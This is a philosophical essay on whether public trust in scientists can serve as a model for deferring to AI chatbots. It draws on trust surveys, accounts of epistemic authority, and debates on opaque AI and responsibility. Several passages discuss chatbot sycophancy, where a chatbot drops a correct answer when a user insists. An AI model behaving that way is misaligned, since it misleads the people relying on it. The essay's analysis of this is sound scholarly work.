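# Where public trust in scientists fails as a model for public deference to AI

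## What the comparison between scientists and AI claims

Most people cannot check what scientists tell them about vaccines, diets or the climate, but they believe much of it anyway. Psychologists, sociologists and philosophers have studied for decades how this dependence works and when it goes wrong. People now take many of the same questions to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language, usually through chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have therefore applied the work on scientists to chatbots, both to explain why people believe them and to advise people on when they should. This assumes that, to the person asking, a scientist and a chatbot are much the same kind of source, one that is better placed to know and whose answers the person cannot test.

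Suppose a man in his sixties sees an advertisement for a food supplement that promises a sharper memory, and asks a nutrition scientist his niece knows whether the capsules work. The scientist replies that the trials were small, that manufacturers paid for most of them, and that she would save the money. That evening he asks a chatbot the same question and gets the same answer in nearly the same words. He can't check either answer, because he would have to find the trials, judge their designs, and guess how many unfavourable results were never published. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) write in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* that people in his position have to ask whom to believe instead of what is true.

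### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is the willingness to depend on a source one cannot check, in the expectation that the source is competent and well-intentioned. Either expectation can fail. The nutrition scientist might know too little about memory research, or she might hold shares in a rival capsule. Hendriks and colleagues also distinguish between informants who are honestly mistaken and those who deceive. They conclude that trust in an expert includes some watchfulness, and that someone who accepts every claim is uncritical rather than trusting.

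Reliance is weaker than trust. It means depending on something because it usually works, with no expectation about its motives. The man relies on his bathroom scales. He may rely on the chatbot in the same way, accepting its answer about the capsules because its answers about train times and recipes have been right, without supposing that it wishes him well. Some philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it.

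Deference is accepting a claim because a source better placed to know makes it, either in place of one's own judgement or by giving the claim extra weight alongside it. The man defers completely if he drops the idea of the capsules because the scientist advised it. He defers partly if the advice leads him to try one month's supply instead of the year's supply he was keen to buy. Trust or reliance can lead him to defer, but neither has to. He may think the scientist able and honest and still buy the capsules because his brother recommends them.

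The number of people who consult chatbots is also poor evidence of how many trust them. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, point out that people who see no alternative may use an AI-driven service without fully trusting it. They borrow the sociologist Brian Wynne's phrase "as if" trust for the public's ambivalent dependence on expert institutions it cannot avoid.

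### Why people trust, and whether they are right to

The comparison between scientists and AI combines two claims that need different evidence. The psychological claim is that people come to believe a chatbot for the same reasons they come to believe a scientist. The claim about justification is that the conditions that make it sensible to believe a scientist also make it sensible to believe a chatbot. Surveys and experiments can settle the psychological claim but not the claim about justification, because many people can trust a source that does not deserve it.

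Researchers who study trust in science and in AI distinguish trust from warranted trust. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) caution that they do not mean to imply that trust is always warranted. They cite experiments on non-white subjects that disregarded ethical rules, and note that this history has made some groups less willing to take part in research. Toreini and colleagues call an AI system trustworthy when it has properties that justify trusting it, and they treat trust as a human response that may or may not correspond to those properties. Trust is warranted only when the source deserves it and the person trusts the source for reasons connected to what makes it trustworthy.

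A difference between the scientist and the chatbot can matter to one of the claims and not the other. If the scientist had invented her account of the trials, her colleagues could find out and her university could dismiss her, whereas the chatbot has no job to lose. The man has never thought about scientific misconduct. He believes the scientist because she works at a university, and he believes the chatbot because it sounds well informed. A psychologist can therefore predict what he will believe without considering the threat of dismissal. But that threat does affect whether he is right to believe her, because it is part of what makes a university job a good reason to believe someone, whether or not he knows about it.

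The reverse also happens. A chatbot will answer a ninth follow-up question as politely as the first, and a busy scientist may not. That patience could easily raise the man's trust, even though it has no bearing on whether the capsules work.

So a finding that people rate chatbots as kind does not show that chatbots are kind, nor does an argument that chatbots cannot be kind show that people will withhold trust. These mistakes are easy to make because the English word "trustworthy" can describe both how people perceive something and what it is actually like.

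### How researchers measure trust in scientists

Nearly all the measures of trust used in this comparison are based on the idea that a trusted party needs skill, honesty and good will. Aristotle thought a public speaker needed roughly these qualities. In 1995 the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman gave the idea its modern form in a model of trust between people at work, with three parts, ability (skill within a particular domain), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person finds acceptable). Psychologists later extended the model to experts, and Toreini and colleagues extended it again, to machine learning, three years before ChatGPT appeared.

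The Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, which Hendriks and colleagues published in 2015, is a questionnaire that measures the three qualities. Respondents rate an expert on a seven-point scale between pairs of opposite adjectives. Six of the 14 pairs measure expertise (competent or incompetent, experienced or inexperienced), four measure integrity (honest or dishonest, fair or unfair) and four measure benevolence (considerate or inconsiderate, responsible or irresponsible). The psychologists designed it for strangers whom people know only from a page of text online. In the first two of their three studies, respondents read a post by an invented science blogger about an invented drug that was supposed to improve mental performance. That case is very close to the man and his capsules, which makes the inventory an obvious candidate for rating chatbots.

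When people learn of an accusation against a human expert, they also rate him lower on qualities the accusation doesn't directly concern, including expertise. In the third study, 137 respondents rated six possible authors of a blog post on neurology. One was a researcher whose colleagues had reported him for withholding results that contradicted his earlier work. His integrity score was 2.40 out of 7, and his benevolence score was almost as low, at 2.51. Another was accused of releasing a drug for profit without properly studying its side effects, and he scored 1.88 on benevolence and 2.41 on integrity. Both men also scored more than a point lower on expertise than equally qualified researchers with a clean record.

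There are two reasons for caution in using the inventory to rate a machine. First, the respondents were Germans, mostly women, with an average age between 22 and 26, and nearly all had finished academic secondary school or university. Second, the adjectives may not suit a machine. The psychologists started with 18 pairs and dropped four that did not fit cleanly under a single quality, including "reliable–unreliable" and "helpful–hindering", which are probably the first words most people would use to describe a good chatbot. The remaining pairs include "well educated–poorly educated", which presupposes a personal history.

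Cologna and colleagues gave one questionnaire to 71,922 people in 68 countries between November 2022 and August 2023, almost entirely online. They used 12 questions to measure four qualities: competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. Openness, which the Muenster inventory leaves out, is willingness to listen to others and consider criticism. The table gives the averages on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with one typical answer for each quality.

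| Quality | Average | Share of respondents who gave a favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% think scientists qualified to do high-impact research |
| Integrity | 3.58 | 57% think most scientists honest |
| Benevolence | 3.55 | 56% think most scientists care about people's well-being |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42% think scientists pay attention to others' views |
| All four | 3.62 | |

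Country averages ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt, and none fell on the distrustful side of the scale. The survey gives little support to the idea of a general crisis of trust in scientists, although online sampling tends to miss poorer and less educated people in countries with patchy internet access.

The 12 questions measure how able, honest, kind and open people think scientists are. Cologna and colleagues measured willingness to depend on scientists separately, with three questions on what they call willingness to be vulnerable to scientific guidance. People who scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other. But the headline figure of 3.62 covers only perceived trustworthiness, so the same figure for a chatbot would not establish that people are prepared to act on its advice.

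### What happens to the scale when it travels

An average score of 4 in one country and 3 in another shows a difference in opinion only if people who think equally well of scientists choose the same number in both countries. Statisticians call this property scalar invariance. Cologna and colleagues tested for it and did not find it. They called the problem common and partly unavoidable in multilingual surveys, and compared the countries with that caveat.

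In January 2026 two communication researchers at Nanjing University released a reanalysis of the data, which they have since revised as Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*. They used a technique called alignment, which estimates comparable scores for each country while letting some questions behave differently in some places. In the version of the analysis closest to the original study, they could align the scores for benevolence and openness and could not align those for competence and integrity. In five other versions, which varied the weighting and the set of countries, competence aligned as well. Integrity failed every time. (In the abstract of their first version, Yang and Ma (2026), in *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness*, named competence and openness as the pair that aligned, but their own tables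 there already showed benevolence and openness.)

The country ranking changed only modestly. With only the two aligned qualities in the score, 62 of the 68 countries changed place, typically by three positions and at most by 15, but the overall order stayed nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means an identical order). Dropping competence and integrity without correcting anything produces almost all of this movement. The original study also linked lower trust to the belief that ordinary people's common sense beats scientific expertise, and Yang and Ma no longer found that link with the aligned scores. This change also came from leaving out the two qualities, since the corrected and uncorrected two-quality scores gave statistically indistinguishable results.

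That lesson also applies to AI. If people rated a chatbot above scientists on competence but below them on benevolence, either could rank as more trusted depending on how the index combines the two qualities, so reporting results for each quality is safer than reporting a single score.

The failure of invariance raises a harder problem for comparing scientists with chatbots. A researcher who asks the same 12 questions about both, and then subtracts one average from the other, assumes that the questions measure the same thing in each case, which did not hold across countries. A respondent who gives a scientist 4 out of 5 for honesty presumably means that the scientist does not lie, but the same score for a chatbot might mean only that its answers are usually right, which is a judgement of competence. Researchers can test for this with the statistical tools that Yang and Ma applied to countries,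 and they should do so before they interpret the gap.

It is less clear how worried to be about integrity in particular. A failed alignment does not show that Egyptians and Finns mean different things by "honest". Yang and Ma traced the failures to numerically unstable solutions, and in the 68-country analysis competence failed while benevolence passed, although the procedure flagged the same share of question baselines (9.8%) for both. Some methodologists also think that the requirement is overstated and that imperfect questions can still support valid comparisons. But integrity failed in all six versions, and it is one of the qualities whose meaning is most in doubt for software. Yang and Ma add that the scale grew out of work with American online samples, which leaves open how well it suits the other 67 countries, let alone a different kind of source.

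Apart from measurement, scientists and AI systems differ in several ways that could undermine the comparison. They may differ in whether they have good will and honesty, and in whether people think they do. They differ in who bears the consequences of a false claim and whose reputation suffers, in the credentials a layperson can read, and in who owns the source and what the owner wants. One model can also give the same mistaken answer to millions of people. For both scientists and AI systems, it is also unclear whether trust determines what people believe at all. Enock and Margetts (2026) found in *Large Language Models in the UK* that UK adults trust LLMs less than experts on most topics, but few experiments compare an AI system directly with a scientist. The human is more often a doctor, nurse or other adviser.

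## The case for treating AI as another kind of expert

If a scientist were worth believing simply because she is right far more often than the people who ask her, a machine that was right just as often would be worth believing too. Motives, reputation and ownership would matter little. Philosophers who argue this way build on the notion of an epistemic authority, a source that is much better placed than a given person to reach the truth in some field and can help that person reach it.

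### Authority without expertise

Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022) treats authority as a relation between a source and a particular person. In a given field and for a given goal, such as knowledge, a source is an authority for someone who correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help them with that goal because it is substantially better placed than they are. A source that is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, because the gap is too small. A quack is not an authority either, however many people believe in him, because their belief is false.

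An authority need not be an expert. Experts know far more than most people, but a grandmother who is no zoologist can be an authority for her grandson on how fish breathe, an example Jäger takes from the philosopher Michel Croce. So a chatbot can be an authority for the man with the memory capsules without knowing as much as a nutrition scientist. It has to be much better informed than he is, and he has to be right in thinking so. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison with human experts on this ground. They say it was meant to establish only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, object that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack. Someone could accept this and still hold that an AI system is an authority for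 a layperson.

In *False Authorities*, Jäger (2024) reworded the handbook chapter's definition to cover "sources", so that it could include AI systems, and left open whether their authority derives from that of humans. He also dropped "prepared", which suggests a willingness that is hard to attribute to a program, and required only that the source be able to help. But he added that the source must reliably show this ability in how it deals with the people who consult it. He had in mind experts such as Larry Nassar, the doctor of the US women's gymnastics team, who knew medicine but sexually abused his patients.

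Chatbots can fall short of that requirement in a less sinister way, because LLMs tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with whoever is asking. If the man insists that the capsules have worked for his brother, and the chatbot then abandons a correct answer, its competence hasn't helped him.

Jäger's definition is also easier to satisfy than the conditions for warranted trust. It requires a true belief about the source but not good grounds for that belief. If the man thinks the chatbot is better informed only because it writes polished sentences, and it happens to be better informed, it counts as his authority even though his trust is unwarranted.

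### Whether an authority needs beliefs

On some accounts of authority, a chatbot cannot qualify because an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate the reasons for them. Most accounts of testimony likewise require a speaker who intends to communicate something. The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that such definitions are too narrow. Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that Hauswald starts from whom and what people defer to, which already includes things other than AI systems that have no beliefs or do not inform anyone by testimony. Hauswald therefore counts as an authority anything that gives indications of the truth strong enough that a person ought to believe accordingly. On that definition, some AI systems are authorities in the same sense as doctors.

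Bell objects that the definition is too broad. Tree rings reliably indicate a tree's age, so they would count as an authority on it, and authority would amount to no more than reliability. Defenders of Hauswald could borrow Jäger's requirement that the source be able to help people with their own questions. A chatbot answers the man's question in words he can follow, and tree rings don't. But Jäger also requires the source to be in a better epistemic position, and the dispute is over whether something without beliefs can be in an epistemic position at all.

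Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as authorities, and takes this as a reason to reject any account that requires an authority to have beliefs. This will persuade people who share the intuition, but others will say that the public has mistaken a good instrument for an authority. Jäger notes that people speak of the authority of instruments, theories and traditions, but he thinks the authority of persons is arguably more basic, since persons produced all of these.

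No experiment could settle this, and Bell suspects there may be no fact to settle, because philosophers devised the category for their own purposes. He proposes to leave the definitions alone and treat an AI system as if it were a human informant whenever that helps with a particular question. To tell when it helps, he adapts a test that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse devised for analogies. A conclusion about human advisers carries over to an AI system if the system shares the features the conclusion depends on and no known difference breaks the connection between those features and the conclusion.

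Bell's test separates the usual reasons for believing a scientist that could also apply to a machine from those that could not. One reason is that the scientist is right much more often than you are, and a machine can be that accurate too. Another is that she would lose her job for inventing results, which doesn't apply to a machine because it has no job to lose. The case for AI is therefore strongest where accuracy alone is enough reason to believe an adviser.

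### Replacing one's own judgement

The boldest account of what people owe an authority relies on accuracy in this way. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the matter, not be weighed alongside them. She calls this preemption, an idea she took from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, in which a legitimate command replaces the citizen's own weighing of what to do.

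Preemption applies whatever the authority believes, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. If the nutrition scientist is an authority for the man, his brother's recommendation and his own impression that his memory has improved should no longer support his belief about the capsules, though he need not forget them. Zagzebski's test for choosing an authority, which does not mention good will, is whether one conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working the matter out alone.

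The main argument for preemption, the track-record argument, is that an authority has a better record than the person asking, so the person does best by adopting its judgements. Raz wrote that when he endorses an authority's judgement, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". Mixing in his own judgement would raise the rate again. Suppose an adviser is right on 90 of 100 questions and a user working alone is right on 60. The user follows the adviser on 80 questions but overrides it on 20 picked at random. On average, she gets 72 of the 80 and 12 of the 20 right, a total of 84 rather than 90, or 0.3 fewer correct answers per override.

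This argument conflicts with a habit that schools and universities encourage. *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, a chapter on distrust of experts, puts part of the blame for that distrust on the ideal of unrestricted use of one's own critical thinking. Thinking for herself feels careful to someone who is right 60% of the time, but over 100 questions she would make 40 mistakes, compared with ten if she deferred to a source that is right 90% of the time.

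Overriding the adviser improves a user's accuracy only if she is right more often than the adviser on the questions she overrides. Suppose that ten of the 100 questions concern her own trade, and that she gets eight of them right and the adviser gets four. If she overrides the adviser only on those ten, she gets 94 of the 100 right, compared with 90 if she always defers.

| What the user does | Right out of 100 |
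|---|---|
| Answers every question alone | 60 |
| Overrides the adviser on 20 questions picked at random | 84 |
| Always follows the adviser | 90 |
| Overrides the adviser only on the ten questions from her own trade | 94 |

So the outcome depends on whether she can pick out those ten questions. Her confidence is a poor guide if she is just as confident about the other 90.

Her own opinion can also show her which of the adviser's answers deserve a second look, even on questions where she should never act on it against the adviser. Suppose the questions are all yes-or-no and her mistakes are independent of the adviser's. The two will agree on 58 questions, where the shared answer is right 93% of the time, and disagree on 42, where the adviser is right 86% of the time. She should side with the adviser in both cases, as she would under preemption. But if she discards her own view, she will be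 90% confident in every answer and will not know which are less reliable. Jäger reports a related argument by Katherine Dormandy, that an authority's word together with an independent reason supports a belief better than the authority's word alone. The benefit disappears if her opinion is not independent, for example if she got it from the same chatbot last week.

### Lange's version for machines

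Lange applies the debate to AI. Under what he calls AI Preemptionism, a user lets the output of a recognised artificial authority replace her own reasons for or against a claim. He replaces Zagzebski's "belief" with "output", so the authority need not have beliefs. The view is appealing because some systems in narrow fields are more accurate than human specialists, do not tire, and improve faster than a person can.

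Lange adds that such systems work without social or economic pressures, which may reduce conflicts of interest. The program itself has no shares or career, but the company that builds it is under economic pressure, and Lange himself later mentions "market pressures to release products quickly and cost-effectively". Commercial pressure can shape a system's answers before anyone asks it a question. The claim about social pressure is doubtful too, because a chatbot that gives way when a user insists behaves much as a person does under social pressure. Freedom from pressure would be an argument for AI only if someone had shown that the developers' interests don't affect the answers.

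Lange still rejects AI Preemptionism, because he thinks three standard objections to preemption grow stronger when the authority is a machine. One is uncritical deference. Authorities do not know everything, and the person asking may have a good reason the authority has missed. Jäger gives the example of the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, prescribed 5,500 feet and a different route, and flew off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed without learning whether the instructor had considered his calculations. Lange worries that an AI system's strong record leads people to assume it has already considered whatever they know. Its reasoning is hidden from them, so nothing corrects the assumption.

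Lange's second worry is entrenchment. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey pointed out that someone raised among extremists will conscientiously choose extremists as authorities, and that under preemption he should then discard the doubts that might free him. Jäger answers that extremists are not better placed to know anything, so on his definition they were never authorities, though he admits that this does not help people who have already chosen badly. Lange thinks AI makes escape harder because algorithms can shape what people see without their noticing, and because AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. The first reason applies much more to social media feeds than to diagnostic programs, which Lange considers the closest to being authorities. The second does not fit current chatbots well, since they often hedge, though their hedges may not appear on the answers most likely to be wrong.

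The remaining objection is that people who defer to AI lose their own reasons and get none in exchange. A doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan drove it replaces her medical reasoning with a conclusion that comes without reasons. Lange also fears that the doctor's skill will fade through disuse, leaving her unable to catch the system's mistakes. The objection applies much more to doctors than to the man with the capsules, who had hardly any reasons to lose. Jäger describes a moderate position on which preemption can be the right response when a person is completely clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. That position makes preemption most defensible for laypeople, who are also least able to establish that a source is highly reliable.

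### Evidence to weigh, and when to withhold deference

In place of preemption Lange proposes a total-evidence view. The AI system's output counts as one weighty reason among the user's others. In practice he turns this into a rule. The user defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders deference in any of these cases:

- the question lies outside the field for which the system has been validated
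- evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The rule is closer to preemption than the view's name suggests. Defenders of preemption also let people stop deferring in some cases. Zagzebski discusses a sensible doctor who suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day, and Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, says that a layperson may reject a putative authority because other authorities disagree or because it makes logical mistakes. Lange's first three conditions also concern the quality of the source, and a preemptionist could easily accept them. The disagreement is over the last condition, which lets a user weigh her own evidence about the question against the authority's answer.

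*Credible LLMs* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Stuttgart, recommends the total-evidence view for AI, whichever view is right for human experts, on the ground that nothing else secures meaningful human control. Lange argues that people should also stay involved because they will sometimes catch the system's mistakes, which makes beliefs more accurate. Oversight has this benefit only if the overseers can recognise the four conditions.

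### Whether a layperson can recognise the four conditions

Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys the strategies people use to judge familiar sources and concludes that chatbots pose a new difficulty. Lange's conditions identify part of that difficulty.

The condition about validated fields suits a program built to read chest scans, because someone can state its task and test it on that task. A general chatbot has no such defined task. It answers questions about supplements, train times and tax with equal fluency, and the man has no way to see where its competence ends. The problem is milder with human experts, since he at least knows what the nutrition scientist's subject is. Even so, *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that the scope of a person's authority is finer-grained than that of their expertise, so a layperson who correctly identifies an expert may still not know which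 of her judgements are authoritative.

Recurring errors are even harder for a layperson to notice, because they show up across many answers to many people, and he sees only the answers he gets, usually without learning whether they were right. He could look for published tests, but then he is trusting the testers, and laypeople may not be able to judge such a record well.

Disagreement is much easier to notice. The man can put his question to both the scientist and the chatbot and compare their replies. But Lange's condition counts only disagreement from a comparably reliable source. His pharmacist's disagreement with the chatbot should move him, while his brother's probably should not. To know whether a source is comparably reliable, the man needs the knowledge he lacked to begin with.

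A layperson has an advantage in identifying independent reasons when he consults a chatbot, because he knows what he typed. If he takes a blood thinner and didn't mention it, he can be certain that the chatbot did not consider it, whereas Bocheński could only guess what his instructor had in mind. But the layperson may not know that a blood thinner could matter to a question about memory capsules. Lange suggests giving the system the missing reason and asking again, which works well when the user suspects that something is relevant. Because of the sycophancy problem, though, a changed answer might mean that the new fact mattered or only that the user seemed to want a different reply.

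Lange concedes that few current AI systems will easily meet his requirements for an authority. They would have to show sustained accuracy, allow continuing checks on their reliability, and give users the means to notice when one of the four conditions holds. He thinks narrow medical imaging programs with rigorous clinical validation come close, but their users are clinicians, who can question an odd result. Clinicians can apply his rule much as he intends, whereas someone using AI at home usually cannot tell when an exception applies and is left with the default, which is to defer. For that person, following the rule is nearly the same as following preemption, and the system may not merit the deference.

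## The case that AI can only be relied on

The case for treating AI as an authority rests on accuracy. Many philosophers of science think accuracy is not enough, because people who cannot check a claim also depend on the honesty and care of whoever makes it. On this view, the man with the memory capsules may rely on the chatbot but would be wrong to trust it, because unlike the nutrition scientist, it can't be held responsible for what it tells him.

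### From unchecked testimony to trust

Scientists cannot check most of what other scientists tell them either, as the philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in 1985. In a large study, one person may collect the samples while another runs the statistics, and nobody on the team can vouch for the whole result. Hardwig concluded that either only the team as a whole knows the result, or each member knows it with trust in colleagues replacing part of the evidence. In 1991 he called the members' trustworthiness "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

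Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, gives the name "necessary trust view" to the position that grew out of Hardwig's work, and argues that it cannot accommodate AI. Slightly simplified, her argument starts like this:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they lack the time or expertise to check.
2. Such dependence calls for trust in the colleagues' honesty and care, and mere reliance on them is not enough.
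3. Only an agent that can take responsibility for its actions is a fit object of trust.
4. AI systems are not agents of that kind.
5. So scientists can rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them.

The step from dependence to trust draws on Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that to trust people is to rely on their good will and not merely on their dependable habits. Philosophers often explain her distinction by saying that we can be betrayed by those we trust but only disappointed by what we merely rely on. The man would be disappointed if his bathroom scales showed the wrong weight, but he would be betrayed if the nutrition scientist turned out to hold shares in a rival capsule.

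Scientists need less from each other than friends do. They have to trust that a colleague has not invented data or cut corners, which is trust in her integrity more than in her benevolence. They also have to accept her judgement on matters that evidence alone does not settle. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt pointed out that researchers constantly trade one risk against another, for instance when they decide how much evidence of harm to require before reporting that a supplement is dangerous. A strict standard will miss some real harms and a lax one will raise false alarms, so the colleague who sets the standard makes a moral choice on behalf of everyone who uses her result.

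Peer review, training and careful record-keeping reduce the trust that scientists need, but Koskinen argues that they do not remove it, because reviewers and record-keepers are people whose sincerity and thoroughness others must take for granted.

Some philosophers reject the claim that only responsible agents can properly be trusted. Philip Nickel argues that trusting something means believing that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it, which can be true of a machine. C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, such as a climber may take towards a rope. Koskinen does not deny that people feel this way about objects, but she separates this feeling from the justification for depending on the object, and says that only the justification matters to a scientific community. If the man felt betrayed by a bad answer, that would not show that the chatbot had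 been a suitable thing to trust.

### Why an opaque system differs from a bridge

Scientists used instruments they did not understand long before AI. On the necessary trust view, they could do so because they trusted the people who designed the instruments, who did understand them and could take responsibility for them. Similarly, a person who crosses a bridge trusts the engineers and builders, not the bridge. If this account also covered AI, it would hardly matter that the system itself is not an agent.

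Koskinen argues that it does not, drawing on the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to someone who does not know everything relevant to how it reaches its results. Usually the person could learn, or could ask somebody who knows. Humphreys called a process *essentially* opaque to a person when it is impossible, given the person's nature, to know all the relevant elements. He thought computer simulations had already become too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. Many AI models are opaque to their own developers in this way. Koskinen concludes that because nobody fully grasps how such a model works, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it, and the scientist who uses it has no one to trust in its place.

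In 2018, Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, garish printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any photograph as a toaster, whatever the lighting or camera angle. It is not entirely clear why the attack works. A researcher would probably notice if her classifier called a seagull a toaster, but she might miss a more plausible mistake that was just as serious.

Koskinen concludes that scientists now work in a way that the best account of scientific trust does not cover. She does not call for them to stop using AI, and she accepts that they may use an opaque system to suggest hypotheses that they then test by other means.

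Her argument is also about scientists, whose position differs from the public's. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* calls experts' trust in one another internal and nonexperts' trust in experts external. The man with the capsules can follow the scientist's reasoning no better than the chatbot's. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, uses this resemblance to argue that the successful division of labour between laypeople and experts can serve as a blueprint for using some opaque AI. But that division of labour works partly because other experts can follow the scientist's reasoning when the layperson cannot, and can expose it if it is bad. If Koskinen is right, experts cannot check an opaque model's reasoning in this way.

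### Whether science needs trust at all

In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) rejects the argument's starting point, that scientists have to trust each other. He defines trusting a scientist as assuming that she has good reasons for what she reports, and relying on her as assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and tries to have them.

Machery explains the difference with baseball. The best hitters rarely succeed more than 350 times in 1,000, so a sensible manager would not bet at fair odds on any of them to hit the ball. The manager still has to put some of them in the line-up. He assumes that they can hit and are trying to, and he chooses well if he goes by past batting figures rather than gut feeling. Machery argues that scientists can treat colleagues in the same way, and are justified in doing so if they choose them by real signs of competence and good intentions.

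Machery grants that scientists do trust each other, but worries that they may often be wrong to. He quotes a senior researcher who stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after some exciting early results, and later discovered that he had made the data up. If science depended on trust, she would have to choose between abandoning her research and continuing to trust without justification. Machery thinks she can instead rely on her colleagues and check their work.

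He does not discuss AI, but his argument suggests a reply to Koskinen. If scientists can do without trusting each other, they lose nothing by using a system they can't trust.

One obstacle to relying on AI in Machery's sense is that the source has to *try* to have good reasons, which we don't require of bathroom scales. It is unclear whether a chatbot tries to do anything. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research write in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that current AI agents are not explicitly truth-seeking and pursue accuracy largely as a means to something else, such as a reward signal in training. That may not disqualify them, since Machery accepts that a scientist can try to have good reasons out of habit or self-interest.

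A more serious objection is that someone who relies on a source in Machery's sense, without trusting it, believes only that what the source says might be true. That belief is weaker still when a result depends on many people. If a finding needs ten independent contributions to be sound, and each has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are is about 35%. Machery accepts this and advises scientists to rely and verify, as the head of a laboratory can do by opening the data file. His argument expressly leaves out the public, and the man with the capsules cannot open the file. Reliance might be enough for a decision as small as whether to buy one month's supply, but it is a weak basis for stopping a prescribed medicine.

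### Testing instead of understanding

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists can be justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation without understanding how it produced them. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. On their account, a scientist may rely on a simulation if she can show that it consistently gives reliable results. Durán and Formanek name four kinds of support for that claim: checks that the program calculates properly and that its results match the world, tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change, the track record of earlier uses of the method, and expert knowledge of the subject. All of this evidence can be public even though the calculation inside the simulation is not.

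*Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a counterexample to Koskinen. The program is opaque, but laboratories can check its predictions by experiment. Duede also thinks the scientific literature gives good evidence that researchers can be justified in relying on such models, though he argues that the basis for this reliance is philosophically new.

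Koskinen objects that computational reliabilism ignores responsibility and does not separate trust from reliance. Its defenders can answer that they leave responsibility out on purpose. The moral choices that Wilholt described are a harder problem for them, because accuracy doesn't settle those choices. Suppose two programs each read 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour, and each gets 950 right. One misses 40 tumours and raises 10 false alarms, and the other misses 10 and raises 40. A patient would have good reason to prefer the second, even though the two are equally accurate.

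Careful testers would catch that difference by counting the two kinds of error separately, without looking inside either program. They would find it harder to tell whether a program reaches its results by acceptable criteria. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) says that developers can often tell by using methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each feature of the input contributed to the output. These methods can show, for example, whether a person's race or gender had too much influence on a classification. Koskinen answers that an explanation produced after the fact may not show how the model reached its result. Peters concedes that no single method is foolproof, and recommends using several together and masking the features they highlight to see whether the model's performance falls.

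Testing is harder for a general chatbot because it has no single defined task. Any test covers only a sample of its uses, and the toaster patch shows that a system can do well on ordinary cases and fail badly on one nobody thought to try.

Computational reliabilism can free scientists from having to trust a machine, but a layperson who accepts a published test result still has to trust the testers.

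### Who can answer for a system nobody fully understands

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) accepts that science needs trust and places that trust in the developers. He thinks Koskinen demands too much when she says that nobody can take full responsibility for a system without fully understanding it. He argues it is enough that people can design, monitor and control the system so that it works reliably and follows accepted procedures. If full understanding were required, he warns, developers could use the opacity of their own products to disclaim responsibility for them.

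He compares the developer with the parent of a three-year-old. The parent does not know everything that goes on in the child's brain, which is more complex than any existing AI system, but is commonly liable if the child damages someone's property. Koskinen replied that she does not dispute this. She regards developers as morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for building tools they can't vouch for. In her view, though, they lack *informed epistemic* responsibility, meaning that they cannot explain and defend the basis of the system's results.

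The example of the child supports her distinction better than it supports Peters. A parent can pay for a broken window without being able to predict what the child will break next. The man with the capsules would benefit from both kinds of responsibility. Someone who must pay for mistakes has a motive to prevent them, and someone who can defend the answer can tell him whether it is right.

A better argument from Peters is that humans are opaque too. Researchers do not have full access to their own thinking, as Koskinen herself says. If nobody could take responsibility for an opaque process, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions, which is absurd.

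Koskinen answers that science does not accept a researcher's private mental processes as a justification. The researcher has to give public reasons that others can examine, even if she reached her conclusion in another way. Peters replies with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan and justifies the diagnosis by pointing to amyloid plaques (protein deposits in the brain), her training on thousands of scans and her excellent record. Peters sees no deep difference between the neuroradiologist's case and that of an AI system, because software can highlight the parts of a scan that influenced the system, describe its training and report its accuracy.

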